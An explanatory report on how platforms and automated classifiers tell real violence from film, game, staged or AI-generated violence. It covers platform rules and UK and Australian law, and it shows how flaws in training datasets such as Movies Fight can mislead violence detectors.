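# Telling Real Harm from Fictional or Staged Harm in Image and Video Moderation

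## What is being told apart, and how a classifier works

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, restricts or takes down. With violent pictures and video, part of the work is finding out whether anyone was actually hurt, because the large platforms treat a real killing filmed on a street differently from a killing in a feature film. Software does most of the first sorting, since no workforce could watch everything users upload. Its only inputs are the picture, the sound and any accompanying text.

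A video shows a man bleeding on a street at night while someone off camera shouts. A passer-by may have filmed it on a phone just after an attack. It may come from a feature film, in which case the man is an actor and the blood is fake. A documentary crew may have hired an actor for a reenactment, a performed reconstruction of an assault that did take place. A player may have recorded it from a video game. Or someone may have typed a sentence into an AI video generator, in which case neither the man nor the street is real. On a small screen, after the platform has compressed the file, these five kinds of video can look much alike.

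### Three questions inside the word "violent"

Calling a shot violent describes its appearance, such as how much blood it shows, what injuries are visible and how close the camera is. It doesn't establish the clip's reality status, meaning whether the harm on screen happened. Harm is real if the recorded event hurt a person or an animal. It is depicted if someone acted it, animated it, played it in a game or generated it with AI. Neither appearance nor reality status determines the clip's use, meaning what the uploader is doing with it, because the same footage can be posted to report a crime or to gloat over it.

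| Clip | Appearance | Did the harm happen? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone footage of a street attack, posted by a witness | Graphic, shaky | Yes | Reporting |
| News footage of that attack, reposted with a joke about the victim | Graphic | Yes | Mockery |
| Fight scene from a feature film | Graphic, lit and edited | No | Entertainment |
| Reenactment in a crime documentary | Mild or graphic | Not in this recording, though the original assault did | Information |
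| Game footage captioned as a real battle | Graphic, rendered | No | Deception |
| AI-generated beating posted as news | Graphic, photorealistic | No | Deception |
| AI-generated beating labelled as a short film | Graphic, photorealistic | No | Art |
| Staged animal rescue in which the animal is injured | Often mild, with a happy ending | Yes | Deception, for views and money |

Machines are best at judging appearance. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, tested several systems on 799 clips, mostly from films, web videos and news. They told the models to judge what each clip showed, even if it plainly came from a film. The best system reached an F1 of 0.968. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged clips that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of clips that should have been flagged and were.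 In one 17-second film clip, a bloodied figure lunges out of a doorway and surgeons in spattered gowns bend over a patient. The model scored this clip 0.986. That score is correct under the instructions, but a platform that treated it as evidence of a crime would report a film to the police.

Some newer test sets do distinguish real harm from fictional harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for image guardrails, which are models that judge whether a picture breaks a safety rule. It gives real and fictional gore separate labels, separates human cruelty to animals from natural predation, and exempts regulated combat sports. However, its label for fiction covers scenes that are "obviously fake". A convincing film scene or a photorealistic AI picture fits neither label well, because it shows no real-world injury but isn't obviously fake.

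A staged rescue can involve real harm, because "staged" means only that someone arranged the scene for the camera. The Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition, a group of 26 animal protection organisations, has described creators who bury animals alive, trap them painfully or let other animals attack them in order to film the rescue. In six weeks the coalition documented 1,022 links to what appeared to be such videos, according to its member Lady Freethinker. World Animal Protection's *New report exposes dangerous fake animal rescues on social media* puts the views at more than 572 million. A gore detector would find little in a video of someone lifting a muddy kitten out of a hole. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* ban staged rescues that endanger the animal, but whether a video breaks that ban depends on who put the kitten in the hole, which the video may not show.

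The same image or video can get a different verdict depending on how it is used. Under Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content*, the rule on gore for Facebook and Instagram, a video of a violent death can stay up behind a warning screen, but it comes down if the caption expresses pleasure in the suffering.

### How a clip becomes a score

In this setting, a classifier is a program that takes in a clip and returns a numerical score for a category such as graphic violence. Video usually has 24 or more still frames per second, and checking them all takes too much computation, so systems check only a sample. The audio-visual model that Mokhtari and colleagues tested received one frame per second, and at most 240 from any clip. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also spaces its samples evenly through the video. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *UNIVID*, their account of ByteDance's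 moderation system, that sampling can miss a violation confined to a single frame.

Much of the evidence is in the sound. Two people annotated a sample of the clips for Mokhtari and colleagues. Of the clips they thought needed attention, one relied on sound or speech in 86% and the other in 94%. Among the moments where the annotators had relied on sound, an automatic tagger detected a violent noise in 76% of the shootings, 25% of the fights and 11% of the abuse. It missed so many because the categories it had learned cover blows and cries poorly.

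Each detector of the older kind checks for violations of a single rule. Engineers collect many clips that people have labelled as breaking the rule or keeping it, feed them to a neural network, and adjust its weights until its output is near 1 for violations and near 0 for the rest. The network learns to rely on whatever features distinguish the two groups of clips, which may not be the ones the rule's author had in mind. It outputs a score without an explanation. When the rule changes, people have to label new clips and retrain the network. ByteDance ran more than 1,000 of these models before replacing them with one multimodal model.

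A multimodal model takes images or video, often with sound and text, and answers in words or labels. In ByteDance's version, an encoder turns sampled frames into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts those into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model also receives an instruction, the title, a transcript of the speech, any on-screen text, and the uploader's nickname and profile. A detector built only on pixels misses evidence about whether the harm is real or how the footage is being used, such as a title that names a film or a caption that mocks the victim.

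Words are awkward to set an alarm on, so engineers turn the answer back into a number. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, explain how TikTok does this. The model has to answer a question about the video with Yes or No. Before it produces a word, a language model assigns every candidate word a raw value. If the values for the two answers are $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, the score is

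$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

With $\ell_Y = 2$ and $\ell_N = 0$, the score is about 0.88. It measures how strongly the model favours Yes, and can be read as the probability that the clip breaks the rule only after engineers have calibrated it against clips whose answers they know. Mokhtari and colleagues, who use much the same calculation, note that such scores cluster near 0 and 1, which limits how finely a platform can rank clips by them.

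On 50,000 TikTok videos, a model of the newer kind built by Wang and colleagues reached a best F1 of 61.3 out of 100, against 36.8 for an older multimodal classifier, and it needed only 2% as much human-labelled data. The gain depended on training with moderation examples, since the same family of model scored only 31.3 without it, worse than the older classifier. The videos were a hard sample because a first filter had already removed the easy ones.

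That filter exists to save money. TikTok's version compares each new upload with a bank of known risky videos and discards 97.5% of the traffic, so only the rest reaches the expensive model. That model never checks the videos the filter wrongly discards, and Wang and colleagues list missed detections among the system's limitations. Cost is also why platforms build small models of their own. Yang and colleagues estimate that theirs costs about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025. Gemini described 63.8% of the rule-breaking events in violent videos, and the smaller model described 56.3%.

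### What happens after the score

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that determines the response. The system acts when the score is above a threshold, and a platform can set several thresholds. For example, it might automatically delete content that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone (these figures are invented for illustration). Milder responses than deletion include a warning screen, an age limit and reduced distribution.

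Human reviewers work through queues of posts. Meta (2024) orders its queues by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. When a classifier estimates that likelihood, its mistakes affect the order. If it gives a real beating a low score because it mistakes it for a film scene, the post will wait longer for a reviewer who could correct the mistake.

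One case shows most of these parts at work. On June 5, 2022, gunmen attacked a Catholic church in Owo, Nigeria, and killed at least 40 people. Within hours, an Instagram user posted a video of bodies on the church floor. The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, described what followed in *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2022). Meta's system matched the post to a similar video in a matching bank, which is a store of known footage, and passed the post to a classifier. The classifier labelled the video as allowed but probably showing violent deaths, which triggered a warning screen. Three users reported the post, but their reports went by mistake to a low-priority queue, and the system closed them unread.

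Three days after the attack, Meta's staff put a nearly identical video into a stricter bank, one that removes every match at once. While the system was searching old posts for matches, the user added a caption describing the attack as sad, with hashtags about guns and airsoft, a game with replica weapons. The system then matched the post and removed it. A human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal.

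When the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the banked video again, found that it broke no rule and removed it from the bank. Meta still defended taking down the post, now arguing that the hashtags made light of the dead. But the system automatically removed any video that matched the bank, so the caption had played no part in that decision. A majority of the Board read the hashtags as an attempt to reach a wider audience and restored the video behind a warning screen, while a minority thought they came across as sadistic. Nobody disputed that the deaths were real, and the disagreement was entirely about how the post used the footage.

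### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

A false positive is a harmless clip that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful clip that it misses. The number of each depends on the threshold. Because real harm is rare among uploads, wrongly flagging even a small share of harmless clips can produce more false positives than correct flags. Suppose that a million clips include 1,000 that show real harm, and that at a given threshold the classifier catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags 10,890 clips, of which about one in twelve shows real harm. If a higher threshold reduces the share of harmless clips flagged to 0.1% but catches only 700 of the harmful ones, about two flags in five are correct, and the system misses 300 real cases instead of 100.

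After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza, so its systems removed posts on weaker evidence. In early 2025 it raised them in the United States, requiring more confidence before removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credits this and related changes with halving mistaken removals there. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, roughly its share of what people view, rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to users sharing more such material, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the rise came from reducing mistakes.

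A better model can reduce both errors at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. In a simulation on ByteDance's traffic, Yang and colleagues found that the new system cut the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%. It also cut the "overkill rate", their measure of wrongly hit videos, from 35.4% to 22.3%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the most recent company-wide figures. About 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. These averages cover every rule, from nudity to drug sales, with no separate rate for violence or for fiction mistaken for real harm. They also exclude violating content that Meta failed to remove.

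A false positive first harms the person who posted, who may be a film-maker sharing a trailer or a witness sharing evidence. In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video from Gaza, filmed after a strike had hit Al-Shifa Hospital or somewhere close to it. In the video, children lie on the ground, injured or lifeless. Meta had lowered its removal thresholds at the time, and its software removed the video. The user appealed, but the software rejected the appeal because a classifier gave the video a high score, the same kind of evidence that had led to its removal. According to the decision in *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta restored the post only after the Oversight Board selected the case. Such removals also deprive viewers of information, which mattered especially in Gaza because outside journalists had little access.

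False negatives also affect viewers, who come upon a killing without warning, but they do more harm to the person in the picture. In December 2023 someone posted a video on Facebook of two bleeding men in Nigeria whom attackers had apparently beaten for being gay. Users reported it several times and three human moderators reviewed it, according to ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says viral video left on Facebook threatened LGBTQ+ people* (2024), but it stayed up and had more than 3.6 million views by February. According to the Board's decision in *Homophobic Violence in West Africa*, the video exposed the men's identities for five months in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships.

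Sometimes the harm is still going on when the clip arrives. If software or a tired reviewer mistakes a live broadcast of an assault for a stunt, a chance to send help is missed. Mistaking a fake animal rescue for a real one also misses a chance to help, because the people who made it will want another animal for the next one. In May 2026, Nicola O'Brien of the animal cruelty coalition said on RSPCA Australia's podcast *Animals on Social Media* (2026) that the coalition was still finding "lots of fake rescue content" on some of the biggest platforms.

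## What platform rules and laws ask of the distinction

Some rules on violent footage depend on how the violence looks, and others on whether it really happened. YouTube also has a rule that depends on whether viewers can tell if the violence is real. Platforms combine these tests within a single policy, so knowing that a clip is fictional isn't enough to decide how to moderate it.

### YouTube's policy, clause by clause

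Many of YouTube's bans on violent footage depend on the uploader's purpose. YouTube removes videos of street fights, road accidents, torture or corpses if the uploader means to shock or disgust viewers, and it looks for signs of that purpose in titles, descriptions and tags. It gives the example of crash footage titled "Warning: Lots of blood". A few bans apply regardless of purpose, including those on inciting violence and on showing corpses with severed limbs. YouTube also bans fights between minors, but it may allow a play fight if viewers can tell that the fight isn't real.

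A separate clause in YouTube's guidelines bans dramatized footage of anything they prohibit if "the viewer is not given enough context" to understand that it was staged. An acted killing can therefore break the rules even though nobody was hurt. In its guide *How YouTube evaluates Educational, Documentary, Scientific & Artistic (EDSA) content*, YouTube compares two videos of people with fatal injuries. The one with production credits is more likely to stay up, because an average viewer couldn't tell whether the violence in the other was real.

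Under the policy, a title or description can also supply this context. YouTube says it generally leaves dramatized violence up when "the content or metadata lets us know" that it is fictional. A film-maker can put "short film" in a video's tags, where YouTube's software will find it but most viewers won't. The guide discounts tags as context for exemptions because viewers don't always see them, but the policy leaves open whether a tag is enough to show that a video is fictional.

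Acted violence that satisfies this clause may still get an age restriction, which hides a video from anyone who is under 18 or signed out. YouTube may apply one to graphic scenes such as torture, dismemberment or mass violence against non-combatants. It is more likely to do so when a scene has human actors than when it is animated or from a game, particularly if it looks realistic. YouTube prohibits videos of real beheadings, but an acted beheading that viewers can recognise as acted may only get an age restriction.

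YouTube has treated game violence more mildly than real bloodshed since it changed its policy in 2019 to separate the two. PC Gamer's *YouTube eases restrictions on violent content in game related videos* used *Mortal Kombat*, a gory fighting game, to illustrate how the old wording could cause confusion. YouTube tightened the rules again in November 2025. Sifaoui (2025), in *YouTube updates gambling content rules, clarifies certification standards*, recorded the new wording for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. According to this record, a reference to violence against non-combatants replaced the phrase about people being tortured, dismembered or decapitated. In June 2026 the policy contained both phrases, so the lasting effect was a longer list of scenes that can bring an age restriction. YouTube still generally leaves game violence up on the assumption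 that anyone can see it is a game, but that assumption fails when someone captions realistic game footage as war.

YouTube can still allow real violence under its exemption for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content. It first checks whether a video breaks a rule, then considers what context the video gives and where that context appears. Most exempted videos give basic facts about the footage, criticize or satirize what it shows, or warn against imitating it. Security footage of a robbery in which people are hurt, for example, is more likely to stay up if the video explains when and where the crime took place and why the uploader posted it, and less likely if someone has laid laughing emoji over it. YouTube decides case by case and doesn't promise that adding context will keep a video up.

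YouTube requires educational footage of graphic violence to include context in the picture or the sound. A title or description isn't enough, partly because viewers may watch the video embedded on another site. For footage of war zones, civil unrest, humanitarian crises and natural disasters, YouTube also accepts context in the title or description. A phone video of soldiers firing on a crowd could therefore qualify with a factual title and no narration, while a phone video of a street robbery with the same kind of title would not. The kind of event determines which parts of the upload a classifier has to check.

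YouTube may remove some footage whatever its context, including footage that the perpetrator filmed during a deadly or major violent event, if weapons, violence or injured victims are visible or audible. In April 2024 YouTube wrote "we do not allow" such footage even with context, but the current version has "we may not allow", which leaves room for discretion. YouTube's guide to exemptions also lists the act of decapitation and unedited copies of terrorist groups' videos as content it may remove even with context.

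YouTube's rules on animals make exceptions for hunting, food preparation and other practices it considers standard, and they allow footage of animals fighting in the wild. Staging can help excuse a video of violence between people, since an acted stabbing hurts nobody, but it counts against a video of an animal rescue. YouTube bans staged rescues that put the animal in danger, so a video can break the rule even if the animal is unharmed.

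### How Meta and TikTok separate fiction from real harm

Meta has separate lists for real and fictional imagery. It removes videos that show a real person's dismemberment, exposed organs, burned body or cut throat, unless the setting is medical. It puts a warning screen over other real violence, including a death or a knife piercing someone's skin, and limits the audience to adults. For fictional people, it applies only the age limit, even to dismemberment.

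The age limit depends on realism for only some of the fictional content listed. It applies to any fictional violent death, including one in a cartoon. It applies to a knife piercing a fictional character's skin only if the image is photorealistic, meaning it closely resembles a photograph or video of a real person. It applies to harm to fictional animals only if the animals look photorealistic.

Meta's rule on sadistic captions widens the difference between the lists. For violence against people, the rule applies to imagery that would otherwise get a warning screen. Fictional deaths don't get one, so a gleeful caption on a film character's death doesn't trigger the rule.

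AI-generated video is hard to place on these lists. Meta's *Policies* page applies the company's standards to all types of content, including AI-generated content. But the list for fiction covers fictional *people*, and a fabricated video of a living politician's murder shows a real person in an event that never happened. A reenactment raises a similar problem because an actor plays a real victim. Meta's published text doesn't make clear which list applies in either case.

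Meta also removes imagery of a violent death at the request of the dead person's family, but only once a police record, death certificate, media report or partner organisation has confirmed the death. No one could apply this rule from the footage alone.

TikTok's rule is simpler. Its September 2025 guidelines, filed with California's attorney general in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), ban depictions of "real-world" graphic violence, such as torture, the shooting of an individual or the moment of someone's death. TikTok allows fictional graphic violence but keeps it out of the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos. It allows real footage in the public interest, such as from a war, with the same feed restriction and an age limit, but still generally removes footage of the moment of a violent death.

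TikTok's rule on animals bans abuse "including staged animal fights". It doesn't use the words "real-world" and has no separate line for fictional cruelty. *Graphic Violence*, from the music-making platform BandLab, explicitly bans animal torture whether it is "real or staged", but allows some fictional violence in artistic work.

If someone presents fiction as fact, TikTok can act under its misinformation rules, which ban hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content that may lead to violence or cause public panic. TikTok could remove an invented battle posted as breaking news under these rules, even though its graphic content rule would allow it.

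TikTok replaced its guidelines on September 24, 2026. ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines*, an automated record of changes to the document, flags only changes to the rules on regulated goods. The rules on graphic violence are therefore probably unchanged, though a machine-written summary is weak evidence of that. The record also includes the requirement that creators clearly label realistic scenes they make or edit with AI.

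### Two laws with opposite tests

British law on protecting children from violent content depends on whether the violence looks real. Section 62 of the Online Safety Act 2023 covers "real or realistic" serious violence against a person or an animal, as well as serious injury in graphic detail. The person or animal need not be real. A convincing film stabbing and an actual one therefore fall into the same category, and services that children are likely to use must protect children in at-risk age groups from both.

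Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) interprets realistic violence as violence that is "accurate or true to life", whether a camera, an animator or generative AI produced it. Ofcom's examples of harmful content include a game clip in which a detailed, realistic human character explodes. It doesn't count as harmful a clip of such a character being punched in an age-appropriate game, or a fictional fight from an age-appropriate film. Ofcom suggests that services consult the games industry's age ratings. In practice the test combines realism with severity and suitability for children, which makes it harder to automate than a measure of realism alone.

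Under the guidance, Ofcom doesn't count depictions of serious war injuries in a journalistic article as harmful, but it warns that graphic footage without suitable context may be, even when it is journalism. It wants children to have access to reporting that explains what they are seeing, especially if the violence is blurred or distant. Services must base their judgements on all the relevant information reasonably available to them, which Ofcom says can include hashtags, comments and the group where someone shared the post.

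Whether harm appears real also matters when content may be illegal, because a service then has duties towards adults as well as children. Ofcom notes that a video may be illegal if it depicts "what appears to be the real and deliberate killing" of people or animals for entertainment or amusement. A platform applying this description has to judge whether the killing looks real and what the footage is for.

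Australia's law depends on whether the violence took place and who recorded it. Parliament passed it in April 2019, weeks after a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Gilbert + Tobin (2019), an Australian law firm, describe it as a response to that footage. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* (2019) covers recordings and streams of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and kidnapping. Two more conditions apply:

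- Reasonable people would find the material offensive in all the circumstances.
- The person who produced it took part in the violence, attempted it, conspired in it or helped with it.

A film scene and an AI-generated killing both fail the first requirement because neither records a murder. The Act also doesn't cover a bystander's video of a real murder, because the bystander had no part in the crime. An attacker's recording is still covered after it has been edited. It is also covered no matter who reposts it, because the test concerns the person who produced the material. The Act treats a killing as murder only if it is a criminal offence, so a recording of a lawful killing in self-defence wouldn't count, however much it looked like a crime.

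A service commits an offence if it recklessly fails to remove covered material "expeditiously" and people in Australia can access that material. A company can be fined up to 50,000 penalty units (a unit is a fixed sum set by the government) or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is greater. If the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has issued a notice about specific material, the court in a later prosecution presumes that the service was reckless unless evidence suggests a reasonable possibility that it wasn't. A service commits a separate offence if it knows about such material, has reasonable grounds to believe that the material shows violence in Australia, and fails to refer it to the federal police within a reasonable time.

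The Act has defences for purposes including research, court proceedings and artistic work. The defence for news requires a report in the public interest by someone working professionally as a journalist. YouTube's exemption has no such requirement and depends on the information the video gives viewers. An amateur who adds careful narration to an attacker's footage might have an argument under YouTube's rules, but couldn't rely on the Australian news defence.

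### One stabbing, four posts

Suppose four uploaders have 20-second clips that look identical. In each, a man stabs another in the stomach on a city street, blood spreads across the victim's shirt, and the victim falls and stops moving. The first uploader cut the clip from a feature film and named the film in the title. The second made a short film and posted the scene without a label. The third is a broadcaster using a passer-by's phone video of a fatal attack. The fourth has the attacker's own recording of a murder.

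| Rule | Film excerpt | Unlabelled short film | News report | Attacker's recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Stays up, probably with an age limit | Comes down if viewers can't tell it is acted | May stay up with an age limit if the report explains the attack | May come down even with context |
| Meta's graphic-content policy | Adults only | Adults only | Warning screen, adults only | Warning screen, adults only |
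| TikTok's 2025 guidelines | Stays up, outside the For You feed | Stays up, outside the For You feed | Generally comes down if it shows the death | Comes down |
| UK duties towards children | Children need protection from it | Children need protection from it | Depends on detail and context | Children need protection from it, and it may be illegal |
| Australian Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Service must remove it |

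YouTube wouldn't remove the film excerpt, because its title identifies it, but may restrict it. When deciding on restrictions, YouTube considers whether a video focuses solely on the most graphically violent part of a film, and these 20 seconds contain little else. Ofcom lists a person being stabbed during a fight among its examples of serious violence, so the film's title doesn't remove the need to protect children. An age rating showing that the film is suitable for children might remove that need, but few films with such a rating would include this scene.

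A classifier could recognise the acting in the unlabelled short film and still reach the wrong verdict under YouTube's rule. It might pick up a clue that ordinary viewers would miss, such as a match with the rest of the film elsewhere online, but the video would still violate the rule because viewers couldn't tell it was staged. Meta's and TikTok's rules on graphic content treat fiction the same with or without a label, though a missing label makes mistakes more likely. If the platforms mistook the scene for a real killing, TikTok would remove a film that its rules allow, and Meta would add an unnecessary warning screen.

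Whether the broadcaster's post is allowed depends heavily on how the editor cut it. YouTube would count the place, date and circumstances as context if the narration gave them, but not if they appeared only in the description, since an ordinary street stabbing doesn't happen in a war zone or during civil unrest. TikTok might accept an edit that stopped before the victim died if it considered the attack a matter of public interest. Blurring the wound would help with both YouTube and Ofcom. If the broadcaster replaced the passer-by's video with the attacker's, YouTube might remove the report despite its narration, and the broadcaster's online host would need a defence under the Australian Act.

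Meta's policy on graphic content treats the last two posts, a passer-by's video of a murder and the attacker's own, alike because it has no separate rule for perpetrators' footage. Other Meta standards, such as those on terrorism, could still lead to removal. In Australia, failure to remove the attacker's video can be a crime, but the law does not cover the passer-by's.

### The facts each rule depends on

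Before engineers can turn a rule into a set of attributes for a model to fill in, they need to know which facts matter. The following table lists those facts and the kind of test each rule applies.

| Rule | Main test | Facts a classifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube on dramatized violence | What viewers can tell | Whether the scene is acted, animated or from a game; what the picture, sound, title and description tell viewers |
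| YouTube's exemption for real violence | Context | What the video explains; whether the explanation is in the picture or sound; whether the event belongs to a war or similar crisis |
| YouTube on perpetrators' footage | Origin | Whether the event was deadly or major; whether the person filming committed the violence |
| YouTube on staged rescues | Origin and danger | Whether the makers arranged the rescue; whether they hurt or endangered the animal |
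| Meta on graphic violence | Whether the person or animal is fictional, then appearance | Video or still; type of injury; medical setting; photorealism; any sadistic caption |
| TikTok on graphic violence | Whether the violence is real | Whether the clip shows a death; whether there is a public interest in seeing it |
| UK duties towards children | Appearance | Seriousness, realism and graphic detail; journalistic or educational context; any age rating |
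| Australian Act | Whether the crime took place, and who recorded it | Whether the violence was a listed crime; the producer's part in it; whether a defence applies |

A model can often judge the type of injury and the realism of the picture from the frames. It can also read a caption and check whether a narrator gives a date and place. The remaining facts, such as whether a killing was lawful, concern events before or outside the recording. Uploaders may state these facts, but they may also lie, and some won't know them because they copied the footage from someone else.

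Rules differ in how much a classifier must establish about a clip. Under the British test, it could treat the film scene and the attacker's recording the same way for child protection purposes, without establishing which was real. Under the Australian test, it would have to determine whether the person filming was involved in the attack, and that person may never appear or speak in 20 seconds of footage. The classifier wouldn't have to determine whether the man in the clip survived, because the Australian test covers attempted murder as well as murder.

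## Training data and the false cues it teaches

A classifier can learn to tell real attacks from staged ones only if its training clips are labeled as real or staged. Public violence-detection datasets seldom include that label. Their labels separate violent clips from non-violent ones or name a type of violence, so one label can cover a beating caught on a security camera, a stunt in a Hollywood film and a volunteer with a toy gun. Some of these datasets also contain a confound, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. A model that relies on the confound scores well on the dataset but fails on other footage.

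### A perfect score on Movies Fight

*Violence Detection in Video Using Computer Vision Techniques* (Bermejo Nievas, Deniz Suarez and colleagues, 2011) introduced two of the first public datasets for detecting fights. One, usually called Movies Fight, has 200 clips of about two seconds each. In *Fast Violence Detection in Video* (Deniz, Serrano and colleagues), two of the dataset's makers later reported that the 100 fights come from action films and the 100 non-fights from existing datasets of human actions.

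Every fight in the set therefore has the lighting, framing and camera movement of an action film, and most of the non-fights probably don't. A model can label nearly all the clips correctly by detecting this style, without detecting punches.

On a platform, asking whether a clip looks like a film gives very different answers from asking whether it shows a fight. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 uploads come from films, and 100 of those show fights. Of the other 9,000, 90 show real fights filmed by witnesses. A model that had learned only to recognize the look of films would flag all 1,000 film clips, including the 900 without fights, and miss all 90 real fights.

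The usual way of testing on such a small dataset can't reveal this problem. In *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory*, Sudhakaran and Lanz (2017) divided the clips into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Their network scored 100%. This method stops a model from scoring well by memorising individual clips, but the test clips come from the same two sources as the training clips, so the confound predicts the labels equally well in both.

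Other networks did the same. *RWF-2000* (Cheng, Cai and Li, 2019) lists results for eight deep-learning methods on Movies Fight, of which seven scored 100% and the eighth 99.97%. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the methods "are all over-fitted" and that the dataset was no longer suitable. An overfitted model has usually learned peculiarities of its training clips and does worse on new ones, but these methods scored almost perfectly on held-out clips. A difference between the sources of the fight and non-fight clips would better explain the scores, but Cheng and colleagues don't raise that possibility.

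The second dataset from 2011, Hockey Fight, gives this explanation some support. Its 500 fights and 500 non-fights all come from National Hockey League games, so a model can't use a clip's source to predict its label. One network given only motion information scored 100% on Movies Fight and 84% on Hockey Fight. A much simpler method by Deniz and colleagues, which reduces each clip to 14 numbers that mostly describe sudden acceleration, scored 98.9% and 90.1%.

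*Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (Aktı, Tataroğlu and Ekenel, 2020) provides more support. Aktı and colleagues tried three networks as the first stage of a fight detector for Movies Fight. Two were general-purpose image networks, and with either of them the best version of the detector classified all 40 test clips correctly. They had trained the third on hockey fights, where a film look could play no part, and with it the detector got between 31 and 36 right. They attribute the drop to the hockey training, and 40 clips are too few to say much more.

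However, an older method that summarises the edges and outlines in a picture scored 49% on Movies Fight, about chance, though it reached 91.7% on the hockey clips. If the film look were obvious in every kind of measurement, this method should have detected it. The confound is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the perfect scores. Running the trained networks on quiet scenes from action films would help test this, but none of these papers reports doing so.

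### Matching the backgrounds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Not only Look, but also Listen*, tried to prevent such shortcuts when they built XD-Violence, a dataset of 4,754 videos totalling 217 hours, drawn from 91 films and YouTube. They took both violent and non-violent scenes from violent films, so a model couldn't label a scene violent just because it came from an action film. They also collected many non-violent videos with backgrounds like those of the violent ones, to stop models from classifying videos by their setting instead of the event.

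The match is imperfect because the non-violent films supplied only non-violent scenes, so a film's genre may still hint at whether a clip is violent. But the mere presence of speech or sound effects does not seem to be a useful cue. Mokhtari and colleagues, who tested violence detectors on this dataset, found speech or other non-musical sound in 96.0% of the violent test clips and 95.3% of the rest.

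Cheng and colleagues built RWF-2000 entirely from surveillance footage, with no film clips in either class. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "real fights" in several languages, cut about 1,000 videos into 2,000 five-second clips and deleted any that looked unrealistic. They also kept clips from the same video together in either the training set or the test set, then checked the most similar-looking clips by hand. Their own network scored 87.25% on this dataset, compared with 100% on Movies Fight. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole drop to the missing confound, but the drop shows that the perfect score on Movies Fight was a poor guide to performance on security footage.

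Aktı and colleagues made a similar collection of 300 surveillance clips, partly because film cameras pan and zoom while security cameras mostly stay still. They found most of their footage on YouTube but took some of the non-fights from two existing surveillance datasets. A model that learned to recognise those two datasets would get some non-fights right without using any information about what people were doing, which is a smaller version of the problem in Movies Fight. This shortcut can't have helped very much, because the best detector reached only 72%.

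None of this work separates real violence from fiction. XD-Violence labels six types of violence: abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shootings. The dataset also includes cartoons and games, yet a shooting in a feature film gets the same label as one in a news report. Training on these labels pushes a model to classify both the same way, and so to disregard any sign that one is acted.

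A dataset that labels footage as real or fictional could have the Movies Fight problem in reverse. If engineers took all their real violence from phones and security cameras and all their fictional violence from feature films, a model could learn to treat polished footage as fictional. It would then tend to dismiss a news crew's high-quality footage of a killing and flag a student's fight scene shot on a phone as real.

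### Acted and simulated violence under the same label

Some datasets contain no real violence. For *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos*, Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues (2020) asked amateur actors to perform punches, stabbings, shootings and beatings in one room at an Italian university. The props were a plastic toy gun, a plastic toy knife and a wooden cane in bubble wrap. The dataset, AIRTLab, contains 230 clips of these acts labelled "violent" and 120 clips of actions such as hugs, high fives and clapping labelled "non-violent".

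Bianculli and colleagues designed the dataset carefully to test whether detectors mistake fast, friendly movement for an attack. They filmed everything in one room, which removed the background as a clue. The props are still a possible confound, because weapons are part of the violent actions and a model could do well on the stabbings and beatings by spotting the knife or the cane. "Violent" here means only that the action resembles violence, so if the clips were labeled by whether anyone was hurt, all 350 would belong in the harmless class.

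*Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022) also used actors. Three cameras recorded ten people, who changed clothes from time to time, performing set actions on a moving bus. The 700 clips labelled violent include fights, thefts and people kicking or tearing at the bus's equipment, so some don't depict an injury. In the other 700, passengers sit, stand or walk.

Researchers use acted violence because real footage of serious violence is rare and raises ethical problems. In *GTA-Crime*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their software places characters at one of 75 locations in the game, sets the weather and time of day, and films a stabbing or shooting from two viewpoints that imitate security cameras. They released 270 of these videos and 262 of ordinary street life to train detectors of real crime.

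Adding game videos to the training data made three of five existing detectors worse at identifying violence in real footage. Kim and colleagues trained each detector on real surveillance videos, then again with the game videos added, and tested both versions on real footage. The largest drop in AUC was from 86.0% to 81.4%. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen violent example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

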